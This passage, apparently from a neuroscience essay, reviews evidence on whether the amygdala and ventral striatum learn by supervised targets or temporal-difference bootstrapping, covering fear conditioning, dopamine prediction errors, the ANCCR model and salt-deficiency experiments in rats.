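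When Grewe and colleagues did their study, the standard explanation of fear learning was Hebb's rule, under which a synapse strengthens when the cells on both sides of it are active together. The rule predicts that cells driven by both tone and shock will respond more to the tone after training. Grewe and colleagues found that 65% of the cells that initially responded to both responded less to the tone afterwards. Of the cells whose response to the tone grew, only 38% had responded to the shock at all. Overall, the response to the tone shrank in about as many cells as it grew.

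The result is easier to understand across the whole population of neurons. Each response of the population can be represented as an arrow in a space with one dimension per neuron. Before training, the arrows for the tone and the shock were 88 degrees apart, meaning the two patterns were almost unrelated. Training roughly doubled the length of the tone's arrow and rotated it by 32 degrees, nearly straight towards the shock's. The more the two patterns converged in each mouse, the more that mouse froze at the tone. The arrow for the second tone did not change in a similar way.

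Grewe and colleagues infer that the amygdala runs a form of supervised learning, in which the population's response to the shock guides the change in its response to the tone. They suggest that the synapses might implement this with a three-part rule that requires activity from the tone, activity from the shock, and a network-wide signal, such as a neuromodulator. In an abstract for the 27th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting, Park and Paik (2018) model the same data with a hierarchical network whose learning rule also departs from Hebb's.

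This is the best direct evidence for a label-like target in the amygdala, but it doesn't rule out bootstrapping. The shock came at the end of the tone and no cue came before the tone, so a TD learner's response to the tone would also become more like its response to the shock. The learner would have to predict a pattern of activity instead of a single number, which the general value functions of Sutton and colleagues allow. A label encoded in the activity of many neurons doesn't fit neatly with either reward models or critics, which both usually output one number. Such a label could preserve information about which outcome is coming as well as how bad it will be.

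Three quarters of the convergence between the patterns first appeared the day after training, although these mice had received no further shocks. The overnight change mostly amplified what the pairings had begun, by a factor of four or five. Both learning rules update the prediction when the error occurs, so neither explains this later growth without some extra process.

The other finding concerns extinction, in which the tone comes repeatedly without the shock and freezing declines. The tone's arrow shrank by about 18% and turned in a new direction, no closer to its original one. Under either rule, the prediction should fall back towards zero, and one might have expected the response to the tone to return to its original pattern. The mice seem to have learned something new about the tone while keeping much of the old memory.

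### Learning from a cue that no longer brings a shock

Second-order conditioning tests the disputed term, γV(next), more directly, because no shock occurs while the animal learns about the new cue. *The Opioid Receptor Antagonist Naloxone Enhances First-Order Fear Conditioning, Second-Order Fear Conditioning* describes a well-controlled version. One group of rats received a first cue paired with a shock, and later a second cue paired with the first. One control group received the first cue and the shock separately, and another received the two cues separately. The rats with both pairings froze more at the second cue than either control group, so the second cue's resemblance to the first can't explain their fear.

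Gewirtz and Davis (1997), in *Second-order fear conditioning prevented by blocking NMDA receptors in amygdala*, tested whether this learning takes place in the amygdala. They injected the amygdala with AP5, a drug that blocks NMDA receptors, which are proteins that many synapses need in order to strengthen. The drug did not reduce the animals' fear of the first cue, and may have increased it, but the animals did not learn to fear the second. If the drug had removed their fear of the first cue, they would have had nothing to learn from, because nothing else in this procedure could teach them to fear the second.

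However, the drug does more than block learning. In other rat experiments, it also disrupted ordinary signalling in the amygdala and reduced freezing at cues the rats had already learned to fear. In Gewirtz and Davis's rats, fear of the first cue remained intact, which suggests that the amygdala could still receive and send signals, but the drug might have weakened signals from the new cue in particular.

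In *The basolateral amygdala is critical for the acquisition and extinction of associations*, Parkes and Westbrook (2010) temporarily silenced the basolateral amygdala in rats with muscimol, a drug that inhibits neurons. The rats needed this region to connect a neutral cue with a learned danger signal, but not to connect two neutral cues. A critic would show the same pattern, because the TD error at a light is zero when the tone that follows it has no value and positive when the tone already predicts a shock.

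The comparison also weakens the idea that second-order fear is only a chain of memories. Rats can evidently store "light, then tone" without the basolateral amygdala. If that memory were enough, silencing the region should have barely impaired second-order fear. This argument isn't conclusive, because a frightened rat might store the same sequence in a different part of the brain than a calm rat does.

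The rat's freezing at the tone might still supply the label for the light. The difference between the two halves of the periaqueductal gray counts slightly against this, since the half linked to freezing at learned cues wasn't needed for learning. But that experiment used innately aversive events, and second-order conditioning might work differently. A more direct test would silence the freezing circuits while the light and tone are paired. If the rats still learned to fear the light, the label would more likely come from the amygdala's own prediction.

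### An opioid signal that moves to the cue

In a September 2026 preprint, *Enkephalin constrains fear learning via volume transmission to the lateral amygdala*, Bagley, Wang and colleagues measured the release of enkephalin, one of the brain's own opioids, during fear conditioning with a sound. The release first came with the aversive outcome, then shifted to the sound as learning progressed. Most of the enkephalin came from a zone between the amygdala and the striatum and drifted into the lateral amygdala. When the researchers reduced enkephalin production in that zone, the signal disappeared and the animals learned more fear.

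Enkephalin restrains fear learning, whereas a positive TD error at the cue should promote it. So although a signal that moves from outcome to cue is often taken as evidence of a TD error, this one has the wrong sign. It may instead carry the prediction, V, that the brain subtracts when the shock arrives. If enkephalin diffuses slowly, it could still be present then. Both supervised and TD learners need to subtract a prediction, so the shift wouldn't show which kind the amygdala is.

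In rats, the opioid blocker naloxone strengthened both fear learning from a shock and second-order fear learning, in which a learned danger signal takes the place of the shock. Because second-order training involves no shock, the drug can't have worked only by making shocks more painful. Opioids seem to limit both kinds of learning, which would make sense if the two share some mechanisms.

### How much to learn from a surprise

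Research in people has found another signal in the amygdala. In *Differential roles of human striatum and amygdala in associative learning*, Li, Schiller and colleagues (2011) scanned volunteers with functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen, while changing which cues predicted an unpleasant outcome. Activity in the striatum followed the prediction error, while activity in the amygdala followed associability, a measure of how much should be learned about a cue.

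*Dissociable Learning Processes Underlie Human Pain Conditioning* describes associability as tracking how uncertain the predictions are and setting the learning rate accordingly. A common version of the model has two updates after each trial:

new V = V + κ × a × error

new a = η × |error| + (1 − η) × a

Here a is the cue's associability, and κ and η are constants the researcher fits to the data. Suppose a has fallen to 0.2 over a long run of accurate predictions and η is 0.5. If a shock with a predicted strength of 1 then fails to arrive, the error is −1, and a rises to 0.6. The person will learn three times as fast from the next error of the same size. An experiment can separate the two quantities because a missing shock lowers the prediction error but raises associability.

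Both the reward model and the critic fix the target of learning but leave the learning rate open, so neither predicts such a signal nor rules it out. Li and colleagues' result is therefore mostly a reason not to read every amygdala response to surprise as a prediction error. The human evidence is also mixed. *The control of tonic pain by active relief learning* found that activity in both amygdalae followed the prediction error of a TD model as people learned which actions relieved their pain. Functional MRI averages over huge numbers of neurons, so both signals could be present in the same region.

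*Instructed knowledge shapes feedback-driven aversive learning in striatum and orbitofrontal cortex* is more useful for the question of inference. One group of volunteers was told which cues were dangerous and when this changed, while another had to learn from experience. The instructions changed responses in the striatum and the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes. The amygdala's responses followed the outcomes people had experienced, similarly in both groups. If those responses were inferred from everything a person knew, the instructions should have changed them too.

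### What is settled about target, horizon and use

Innate reactions and the events that trigger them supply targets for the amygdala, since shocks, innate threats and direct stimulation of a defence circuit can all drive fear learning. The second-order experiments make it likely that learned cues supply targets too, although they can't yet show whether the cue's prediction acts directly or through the reaction it provokes. *Primate Amygdala Neurons Simulate Decision Processes of Social Partners* suggests that the range of targets is wider still. Single amygdala neurons signalled an object's value whether the monkey had learned that value from its own rewards or by watching another monkey choose. A learner whose only targets were its own innate reactions would have difficulty learning values by watching.

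Fear conditioning with a long, steady tone provides little evidence about how far ahead the amygdala predicts, but recordings from monkeys provide more. Belova, Paton and Salzman (2008), in *Moment-to-moment tracking of state value in the amygdala*, found neurons whose responses to several successive events in a trial were consistent with the value of the monkey's current situation, which is the quantity a critic estimates.

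Other amygdala neurons predict several steps ahead. *Primate amygdala neurons evaluate the progress of self-defined economic choice sequences* (Grabenhorst, Hernadi and Schultz, 2016) recorded from monkeys that made a series of choices on the way to a reward. Some neurons responded more strongly with each step, and the build-up was steeper when the monkey was going to make fewer choices. A critic's value would also rise as the reward came closer, but it shouldn't depend on who chose the sequence. The build-up typically disappeared when the experimenters dictated the sequence, even though the monkeys expected a similar reward, so these neurons seem to track the monkey's progress through its own plan.

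*Dynamic coding and sequential integration of multiple reward attributes by primate amygdala* (Grabenhorst and Báez-Mendoza, 2025) reports that some amygdala neurons in two monkeys signalled the probability of a reward regardless of its size. Others combined probability and size, and some signalled risk, meaning how much the reward might vary, although an ordinary critic would need only the average. The amygdala can evidently predict beyond the next moment, but none of these recordings shows that it adds up discounted future events, as a critic should.

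The amygdala's output triggers defensive reactions and, through the pathway that Ozawa and colleagues found, reduces the signal that trains it. Some of its activity can also train behaviour. When researchers stimulated mice's PKC-δ cells on one side of a chamber, the mice avoided that side the next day. The cells' activity here resembles a reward model's output, which serves directly as reward or punishment, but the stimulation may only have imitated the shock signal that these cells normally relay. To show that the amygdala's prediction trains behaviour as a critic's would, an experiment would have to find that changes in the prediction train behaviour and that a high but steady prediction does not.

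## Does the ventral striatum learn as a temporal-difference critic would?

For the amygdala, the hardest thing to establish is whether a learned prediction can itself act as a teaching signal. This is easier to test in the ventral striatum, because its likely teaching signal is dopamine from the midbrain, which researchers can record, add or suppress within a fraction of a second.

### The dopamine hypothesis

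Schultz, Dayan and Montague proposed in 1997 that dopamine neurons broadcast a temporal-difference error. *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning* (Niv, Duff and Dayan, 2005) gives a version in which brief firing above the resting rate signals a positive error in the prediction of future reward, and firing below that rate signals a negative error.

Suppose a reward of 1 comes one step after an unpredictable cue, and γ is 0.9. Before learning, the error is 0 at the cue and 1 at the reward. After learning, the prediction jumps from 0 to 1 when the cue appears, so the error there is 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. The error at the reward is now 1 − 1 = 0. If the reward doesn't come, the error is 0 − 1 = −1. Schultz's group had recorded this pattern in monkeys.

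A predictor trained only on labels would make the same errors at the reward. Its errors would fail to explain only the burst at the cue, and even that burst might be the prediction itself rather than an error used for learning.

The pattern reaches the ventral striatum. *Tamping Ramping* reports that dopamine in the nucleus accumbens rose at the reward before training and at the cue afterwards. Negative errors are harder to see, because dopamine neurons fire slowly at rest and can't slow down much further. When a reward follows a cue only some of the time, positive and negative errors should cancel out in an average over many trials. Niv and colleagues worked out that the low resting rate compresses the negative errors, so the average climbs as the time of the reward approaches. An experiment had recently found such a climb, and the experimenters had interpreted it as a signal of uncertainty.

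The hypothesis also requires a source for the prediction. In 2004, O'Doherty and colleagues reported from brain scans that activity in the ventral striatum fitted a critic, while activity in the dorsal striatum, above it, fitted an actor. That year, Seymour and colleagues found that ventral striatal activity followed a TD error as people learned about cues that predicted other cues for pain. Both studies helped make the ventral striatum the favoured candidate for the source of the prediction. But a scanner can pick up signals arriving in a region as well as those it sends out, so a TD error in the ventral striatum might be incoming dopamine.

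In the preprint *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) looked for the neural circuit that performs the subtraction. They recorded from large numbers of neurons and used light to stimulate chosen cells. In some experiments, they replaced natural rewards with stimulation of the dopamine fibres in the accumbens. They found that accumbens neurons with the D1 type of dopamine receptor drive the dopamine neurons through something close to a TD computation.

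To produce γV(next) − V(now), the striatum's signal must excite dopamine neurons with a weight of γ and, a moment later, inhibit them with a weight of 1. A steady signal then nearly cancels itself, and a rising one produces a burst. The excitation would let a prediction drive learning, which a label-trained predictor doesn't require. Such a predictor would need only the inhibition, to reduce the response to an expected reward.

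### Does the burst at the cue teach?

Simple TD learning predicts that the dopamine response shifts gradually backward in time, from the reward toward the cue, as an animal learns. Experimenters looked for this shift in dopamine recordings for years and didn't find it. Amo, Matias and colleagues (2022), in *A gradual temporal shift of dopamine responses*, found conditions in which it appears in mice, both in the activity of dopamine neurons and in dopamine release in the ventral striatum. A label-trained predictor has no obvious way to produce this shift.

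The timing doesn't always seem to fit a simple critic, though. According to *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling*, the response to a predicted reward in the mouse ventral striatum fell within a single session, while the response to the odour that predicted it took weeks to grow. Some lag is expected in TD learning, because the error has to travel back through the moments between odour and reward, but simple TD models don't easily explain a lag of weeks. The mice also started to lick in anticipation long before the odour response developed. Taken alone, the response to the reward would fit the Rescorla-Wagner model, a classic theory of conditioning that moves a prediction towards the outcome of each trial, as a label learner does.

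*Higher-Order Conditioning and Dopamine* reviews a more decisive test by Maes and colleagues. They taught 16 rats that a cue predicted food, then stopped giving the food and played one of two new sounds before the cue. After one sound, they used light to suppress the rats' dopamine neurons for 2.5 seconds around the start of the cue, which prevented the dopamine burst. After the other, they suppressed the neurons for just as long, but a couple of minutes later. When the rats then heard each sound alone, they went to the food port less for the sound from the trials without the burst. A separate group of rats showed the same result.

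Suppressing a prediction could have produced this result as easily as suppressing an error, because the error at the cue is calculated from the prediction. So Maes and colleagues also used blocking, in which an animal that already expects food after one cue learns little about another cue presented with it. If the burst carried the prediction, removing the burst should make the food surprising again and let the rats learn about the added cue. They didn't, so the light had evidently removed an error and left the prediction intact.

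A label-trained predictor cannot explain this result. If the only labels came from food, the rats would have learned about neither sound. A learned reaction could still supply the label in the amygdala, but that explanation fits these results poorly. The light did not make the rats go to the food port less during training, so that reaction was still available as a label, yet the rats learned less. If the dopamine burst itself were the label, the target would be bootstrapped, because the burst at a learned cue exists only because the brain has learned to predict food.

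Dopamine also affects behaviour at the moment of its release, which can confound experiments of this kind. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (2026) models an experiment in which researchers excited dopamine neurons as a cue came on. Anticipatory licking was high if the cue had come with reward and stayed low if it hadn't. Maes and colleagues avoided this problem by testing the new sounds later, with the light off.

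### Sums and discounts

Dopamine neurons respond more strongly to a cue when the reward it predicts is larger or more probable. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* reports that they don't distinguish a larger, less likely reward from a smaller, more likely one when the average payoff is the same. A critic needs this kind of signal, but a label learner trained on squared error also learns to predict the average outcome.

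Sequences of rewards are more informative. *Updating dopamine reward signals* describes a multi-step task in which the chance of reward rose towards the end. The discounted sum of future rewards was therefore highest in the middle, when good odds were near and several chances remained. Monkeys' dopamine responses closely matched the TD error calculated from that sum. A prediction of only the next reward would have kept rising to the end. The finding supports a critic's long horizon, but it does not show that the critic bootstraps, because a learner fitted to recorded totals could also have matched the responses.

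The system seems to have more than one discount factor. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* found that dopamine signals in the rat striatum discounted future reward most slowly in the ventral part, faster in the upper middle part and fastest in the upper outer part. The ventral striatum also averaged past rewards over the longest period. Masset and colleagues (2025) found different discount factors among individual dopamine neurons.

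A mixture like this would change how the whole animal discounts. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, built a model from many small learners, each with its own γ. Each one discounts exponentially, but together they discount hyperbolically, which means that value falls steeply at first and then more and more slowly. The reason is easiest to see when the values of γ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average weight on a reward d steps away is then

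∫₀¹ γ^d dγ = 1/(1 + d)

A reward one step away gets half the weight of an immediate reward, and a reward nine steps away gets a tenth. A single learner that halved the weight at every step would give the reward nine steps away a weight of about 0.002.

A label-trained predictor's forecasts could also weaken with delay, but label training alone would not explain why neighbouring regions with the same experience differ so regularly in how fast their forecasts weaken. A set of critics with different discount factors would show these differences.

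### What damage to the ventral striatum takes away

If the ventral striatum supplies the prediction, dopamine neurons should respond to every reward as if it were unexpected once that region is gone. Takahashi, Langdon and colleagues (2016) tested this in rats in *Temporal Specificity of Reward Prediction Errors Signaled by Putative Dopamine Neurons*. They damaged the ventral striatum on one side of the brain in seven rats and performed a sham operation on nine others. The rats sniffed an odour and then went to one of two wells for sugar water. The researchers sometimes changed the delay before a drop arrived, from between one and seven seconds to half a second or the reverse, and sometimes added or removed a second drop.

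In the sham group, dopamine neurons responded to both kinds of change, and the responses faded as the rats learned. In the other rats, neurons on the damaged side of the brain still fired when an extra drop arrived but did not respond to changes in timing. They behaved as though a drop was expected at whatever moment it came.

Takahashi and colleagues conclude that the popular account, in which the ventral striatum supplies the whole prediction, can't be right in its strong form. This conclusion calls for caution because the lesions affected on average 57% of the targeted area, and only on one side. The rats had also trained for a long time before the recordings began, and the ventral striatum may matter more broadly early in learning. But if the surviving tissue had been supplying the rest of the prediction, rats with more damage should have shown a larger effect, and they did not.

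The computer model that reproduced these results uses the TD rule to learn how much reward to expect. Separately, it learns how long each stage of a trial lasts by averaging the durations it has observed, and it uses these averages to determine when a missing reward is late enough to count as an error. Blurring the learned durations imitated the lesion, but deleting the learned values did not. An observed duration is a true label because it comes from outside the learner. So the part of the model that represents the ventral striatum's contribution learns by supervision, and the bootstrapping happens in the part that learns values.

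Two other findings support a special role for the ventral striatum in timing. In an earlier experiment that Takahashi and colleagues cite, healthy rats responded more and more during a long cue as the reward approached, while rats without a working ventral striatum responded at a constant level. *Dissociable Reward and Timing Signals in Human Midbrain and Ventral Striatum* reports that in people, activity in the midbrain matched a TD error, but activity in the ventral striatum followed how accurately the volunteers predicted the time of the reward. This conflicts with the simplest reading of the 2004 scans. However, the task was mainly about timing, and the paper's own interpretation is that the ventral striatum follows whatever the task demands.

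*Amygdala and Ventral Striatum Make Distinct Contributions to Reinforcement Learning* (Costa, Dal Monte and colleagues, 2016) compared the effects of damage to the two regions in monkeys. Monkeys needed the amygdala to learn which choice was better whether rewards were certain or random, but they needed the ventral striatum only when rewards were random. If all reward learning depended on a critic in the ventral striatum, they would have needed that region in both cases. Monkeys with ventral striatal damage also chose faster and made more mistakes as a result, so the damage may have affected more than learning.

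This evidence makes it less likely that the ventral striatum is the critic by itself, but it doesn't count against TD learning in the brain as a whole. Campbell and colleagues' circuit is strong evidence that the ventral striatum is at least part of the critic, and the lesion results suggest that other regions can predict the amount of reward without it.

### Learning backwards from the reward

Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, dispute the TD hypothesis itself. They propose that an animal that receives a reward looks back to see which cues came before it, and that dopamine signals that an event is worth tracing to its causes. They ran eight tests in mice to distinguish this idea from TD learning, and report that every observation agreed with their proposal.

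Their model, called ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), first estimates how often a cue precedes a reward and then turns this into a forecast with Bayes' rule:

p(reward | cue) = p(cue | reward) × p(reward) / p(cue)

Suppose a mouse hears 20 tones and gets a drop of sugar water just after ten of them. Every drop follows a tone, so p(cue | reward) is 1. Drops are half as common as tones, so the chance of a drop after a tone is 0.5. The mouse can estimate this probability without comparing successive predictions.

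ANCCR resembles a learner trained on labels in hindsight, because it assigns credit to earlier events after the outcome occurs. The resemblance is incomplete, since ANCCR computes contingencies for every pair of events and so can also learn that a new cue precedes an old one.

*Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (Qian, Burrell and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment for which the two theories predict different results. Thirsty mice learned that water followed odour A 75% of the time. In the next phase, one group also got water without warning between these trials. Another group got the same amount of extra water, but after a new odour, C. In both groups the chance of water on trials without odour A rose from 0 to 0.5, so by the usual measure odour A became less informative by the same amount. The mice that got water without warning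 licked less at odour A, and their dopamine response to it fell sharply. In the mice that smelled odour C before the extra water, licking at odour A stayed the same and the dopamine response fell less.

The TD explanation relies on subtracting the value of waiting between trials from the discounted prediction at the odour. Suppose odour A raises the prediction to 0.7, γ is 0.9 and waiting has a value of 0.1. The error at the odour is then 0.63 − 0.1, or 0.53. If free water raises the value of waiting to 0.3, the error falls to 0.33, even though odour A predicts what it did before. Announced water raises the value of waiting by less, because the mouse still has to wait for odour C and then for the water. ANCCR predicted similar falls in both groups. Qian and colleagues tried 21,000 combinations of ANCCR's settings, and none reproduced the data.

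TD learning matched the results only with the right description of the situation. A version that ignored the gaps between trials predicted no change, and one with a perfect clock predicted a fall in both groups. The version that worked treats the mouse as unsure whether the next trial is imminent, and more confident that it is as time passes. Qian and colleagues also trained a neural network by TD learning on only the odours and the water, and it developed a similar description on its own, which suggests that the description wasn't just chosen to fit the results.

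*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, published in January 2026, defends ANCCR by proposing that a mouse may come to treat two odours as equivalent when they lead to the same water. In the group with announced water, some odour still preceded every reward, which would protect the association, whereas free water would break it. This is plausible, and Qian and colleagues' own network represented odours A and C almost identically. But it explains less well what happened after odour B, which meant no water. Mice getting free water stopped licking at odour B and slowly resumed over several seconds, as they should if they increasingly expected water.

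This dispute matters less than one might expect for the comparison with label learners. A label-trained forecast for odour A would have stayed at 75% in both groups, so the change in dopamine shows that something subtracts an earlier expectation from a later one. But a brain could learn both expectations from observed totals and subtract one from the other afterwards.

### Why ten times fewer rewards can teach as much

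The strongest recent evidence for ANCCR concerns the speed of learning. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) trained mice to expect sugar water after a tone. One group had about a minute between trials and the other had ten minutes, so in an hour of training a day the first group got 50 pairings and the second got six. The mice with short gaps needed 94 pairings on average before they licked at the tone, and those with long gaps needed 8.8. Both groups therefore took about the same total time to learn, although the mice with long gaps had about a tenth as many pairings.

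The dopamine response to the tone followed the same rule, appearing after 36 pairings in one group and 3.6 in the other. It appeared well before the licking did, the reverse of the order in *Opposite initialization*. The rule held when rewards were 30 seconds to ten minutes apart, and mice learning about shocks showed a similar pattern. It failed when rewards were an hour apart, where the mice needed 3.6 pairings instead of the predicted 1.3.

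Burke and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. Mice with one-minute gaps but only six pairings a day learned no faster per pairing than mice given 50, so neither thirst nor a night's sleep explains the difference. Extra drops of chocolate milk between the sugar-water trials slowed learning only slightly, which suggests that learning depends mainly on the time between rewards of the same kind.

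ANCCR predicts the rule. It updates p(cue | reward) only when a reward comes, but it continuously updates its estimates of how common rewards and cues are. Bayes' rule combines these estimates properly only if they cover the same stretch of the past, so when rewards are ten times rarer, each one has to count ten times as much. The usual TD models don't make this adjustment. On the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit on which lower is better, the best ordinary TD model scored 445.5 and ANCCR scored 347.2.

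However, a TD model scored 352.7 when the researchers scaled its learning rate by the time between rewards. This closed most of the gap, though the model still failed to match the final size of the dopamine response. As with associability in the amygdala, a rule for the learning rate can't by itself show where the target comes from. ANCCR's advantage is that the rule follows from its design, whereas researchers have to add it to a TD model.

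The time between rewards also affects the shape of the dopamine signal. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* reports that when mice ran down a virtual hallway for sugar water, dopamine climbed steadily during each run if the gaps between runs were short, but not if they were long. A critic whose predictions have settled should produce almost no error between the start of a predictable run and the reward, so TD models need extra assumptions to explain the climb.

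Coddington, Lindo and Dudman argued in 2023 that the animal adjusts its policy directly and that dopamine sets the learning rate, which is how much the policy changes after each experience. Such an animal could learn without a critic, much as GRPO trains a language model without one. Maes and colleagues' experiment doesn't refute this, since suppressing a learning-rate signal at the learned cue would also have reduced learning about the sound before it. But the rats in that experiment learned about a sound when no food followed, so the account still has to explain how the learned cue could drive learning in place of food. A critic explains this with the same rule it applies to food.

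### Predictions of more than value

Some results are hard to explain with either label learners or ordinary critics. If dopamine carries a TD error, artificially adding dopamine should raise the value of the cue that came before it. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* tested this in three experiments with rats. The cues gained no value, but the rats learned to associate them with the events that followed, whether those were rewards or neutral cues.

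*Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors* describes an experiment in which fourteen rats learned that cue A led to cue B before either cue was linked to food. Cue B was then paired with food. When cue A returned, the rats went to the food port more than they did for a control cue. A TD learner that only stores values would have given cue A a value of zero, because cue B had no value yet when the two appeared together. A label learner would have done the same, because food never followed cue A. The rats must have combined two memories, and the study found that dopamine neurons used values inferred this way as well as stored ones.

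Takahashi, Stalnaker and colleagues (2023), in *Dopaminergic prediction errors in the ventral tegmental area*, recorded from the midbrain region that supplies the ventral striatum with dopamine. They concluded that the errors there reflected several predictions running in parallel, whereas a standard critic learns one value for each moment in a single chain. Bootstrapping doesn't require a single chain, though, since the parallel predictors on Sutton and colleagues' robot also bootstrapped.

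## What happens to the predictions when the animal's needs change?

The rats that connected cue A with food through cue B must have stored which event follows which, as well as how good each cue is. Researchers can also look for such memories by changing an animal's bodily needs, because this can make an outcome better or worse before the animal meets it again. A rat that normally finds very salty water disgusting likes the taste when its body is short of sodium. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, the psychologist Frederick Toates suggested in the 1980s that how strongly a learned cue attracts an animal also depends on the body's current state.

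### What a cached value leaves out

A cached value is a stored number for how good a situation is, with no record of which outcome produced it. Suppose a cue comes just before a squirt of salty water, which a rat's brain scores at −1. After enough trials, a critic gives the cue a value of −1. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, write such a value as V(s, m), where s is the situation and m is the animal's motivational state, such as hunger. The TD errors that trained the value came from rewards in state m, so the learning rule doesn't specify how the value should change if that state changes.

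So if the rat runs short of salt and the squirt is now worth +1, the cue's value stays at −1 until the rat tastes the salt again. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first taste raises the value to 0 and the second to 0.5.

A prediction of the taste itself behaves differently. Suppose the cue evokes a forecast of saltiness, S, with a strength of 1, and the body's need sets a weight, w:

value = w × S

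When the body has enough salt, w is −1. When the body runs short of salt, w becomes 1 and the cue's value immediately changes sign. The rule that sets w could be innate, since a lack of salt can kill an animal before it learns the rule by trial and error.

A label learner trained on how nasty each squirt was would also keep predicting −1, so the test is mainly evidence about what the brain predicts, not how it learns to predict it.

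An animal that has often been hungry and often been thirsty may have learned a separate value for each state. When its needs change, it could then adjust from memory. A convincing test therefore needs a state that the animal has never experienced.

### A lever that rats had learned to avoid

*Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013) used salt deficiency, which laboratory rats normally never experience. Robinson and Berridge trained 12 rats with a metal lever that came out of the wall while a sound played. A pulse of salt solution then went into the rat's mouth through an implanted tube. The solution was about three times saltier than seawater, and rats usually won't drink it. A lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, predicted sugar water, and a third lever predicted nothing. Pressing the levers had no effect on what the rats received.

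The rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall. After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the brain's signals of sodium deficiency. The next day, they presented the levers without liquid.

When the salt lever first appeared that day, the rats went to it and within a few seconds were sniffing, grasping and nibbling it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They treated the sugar lever as before and still ignored the third lever, so the drugs hadn't simply made them more excitable or fonder of levers.

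The innate reactions changed too. During training, the salt lever had made the rats gape, as they do at disgusting tastes. Now it made more than 80% of them stick out their tongues or lick their paws, as they do at pleasant ones. The rats didn't taste the salt solution again until later that day, when they reacted to it with pleasure.

A single cached value would have kept the rats away from the lever on that first presentation. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* also describes earlier experiments, some from other laboratories, that support the result from these 12 rats. In those experiments, rats that had tasted salt mixed into a sour or bitter liquid sought out that liquid when they first ran short of salt, even when the liquid contained no salt.

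Once the rats' sodium levels had recovered, the salt lever attracted them much less. This reversal is weaker evidence, because the rats had already learned what the lever meant when their sodium levels were normal. Byrnes has suggested an alternative explanation for the main result, which is that the rats may occasionally have been slightly short of salt while eating slightly salty food, and generalised from that. He thinks this is less likely than an innate rule, but worth checking.

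In separate rats, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that marks recently active neurons. The salt lever and the salt deficiency together raised Fos strongly in the nucleus accumbens and in the midbrain region that supplies it with dopamine. The deficiency alone had a much smaller effect in the accumbens and no significant effect in the midbrain region. So the circuits that most resemble a critic are also active when a cue's value changes without new learning, although Fos can't show whether they compute the new value or only respond to it.

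### Actions that need a taste first

Experiments by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine seem to show the opposite. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. Then they made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected both devices. Sugar water should now have been the better goal, but the rats pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain.

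Other rats had received sugar water and pellets before the training, with no lever or chain present. Those that had been thirsty at the time later pressed the lever much more than they pulled the chain, while those that had been hungry showed no preference. Researchers call this incentive learning, because the animal has to experience an outcome in a given state before its actions reflect how good the outcome is in that state.

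The rats that had drunk sugar water while thirsty had never pressed the lever in that state. They must have combined what the lever produced with how good sugar water had tasted when they were thirsty, rather than relying on a single number stored for the lever. The other rats had no value for sugar water when thirsty. Rats given weaker sugar water didn't need to have drunk it while thirsty, perhaps because it tasted enough like the plain water they had drunk when thirsty all their lives.

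### Byrnes's reconciliation

In 2024, Byrnes proposed an explanation for both results. He distinguishes one large predictor of how well things are going overall, which he compares to a critic, from hundreds of small predictors of particular reactions, such as salivation. In his account, the steering subsystem has an innate rule that salt is good when the body is short of it. In the salt experiment, the lever triggered a forecast related to the taste of salt, and the steering subsystem responded differently to the same forecast once the rat needed salt.

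On this account, the thought of pressing the lever in Dickinson and Balleine's experiment didn't trigger a strong enough forecast of drinking. The steering subsystem had the rule that drinking is good when thirsty, and the rest of the brain expected a drink, but the brain never combined the two. The overall predictor could learn how good it was to drink sugar water while thirsty only when a rat did so.

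Byrnes suggests delay is the main reason for the difference. The salt arrived just as the lever withdrew, but a rat that pressed for sugar water still had to walk to the drink and open a flap. He thinks forecasts of particular reactions fade quickly with a few seconds' delay or a little distraction, while the forecast of overall value extends much further into the future.

Balleine's work supports this. In a 1992 experiment, he trained hungry rats to press a lever for food and tested them when they were full. They still pressed the lever often but seldom opened the flap to the food. Rats trained when full and tested when hungry did the reverse. The smell of food behind the flap might explain these results, but a more systematic study in 1995 also found that prior experience mattered less for actions closer to the outcome.

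Dickinson describes an experience of his own that fits the same pattern. On holiday in Sicily, he ate watermelon in the afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he set off to find more watermelon, and felt nauseous only when he got close to the stalls. In January 2026, Byrnes added that his explanation had been too simple, because after a bad enough experience even the distant thought of a food can make a person nauseous.

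Byrnes's account can explain a 1983 experiment by Dickinson and a colleague that looks like a counterexample, but he developed the explanation after the result was known. Rats newly short of salt pressed a lever more without first tasting salt in that state, even though the drink was some way from the lever. They pressed just as much when the lever had given them plain water and salt water had become available independently of it. Their motivation therefore seems to have come from being in a cage where they had tasted salt, not from a specific expectation about the lever. A stronger test would put a gap of several seconds between Robinson and Berridge's lever and the salt. On Byrnes's account, this should greatly weaken the instant attraction to the lever.

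Even if that experiment succeeded, it wouldn't show how the small predictors learn, because the forecasts of a critic with a low discount factor also fade within seconds.

Dayan and Berridge also discuss Daw and colleagues' 2005 explanation for incentive learning. Perhaps the rats could work out that sugar water was now better, but were unsure because the state was new, so they followed an established habit until tasting the sugar water removed the doubt. In the salt experiment, the rats didn't have to judge whether an action would produce the outcome, so they had less to be unsure about.

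### A model of outcomes

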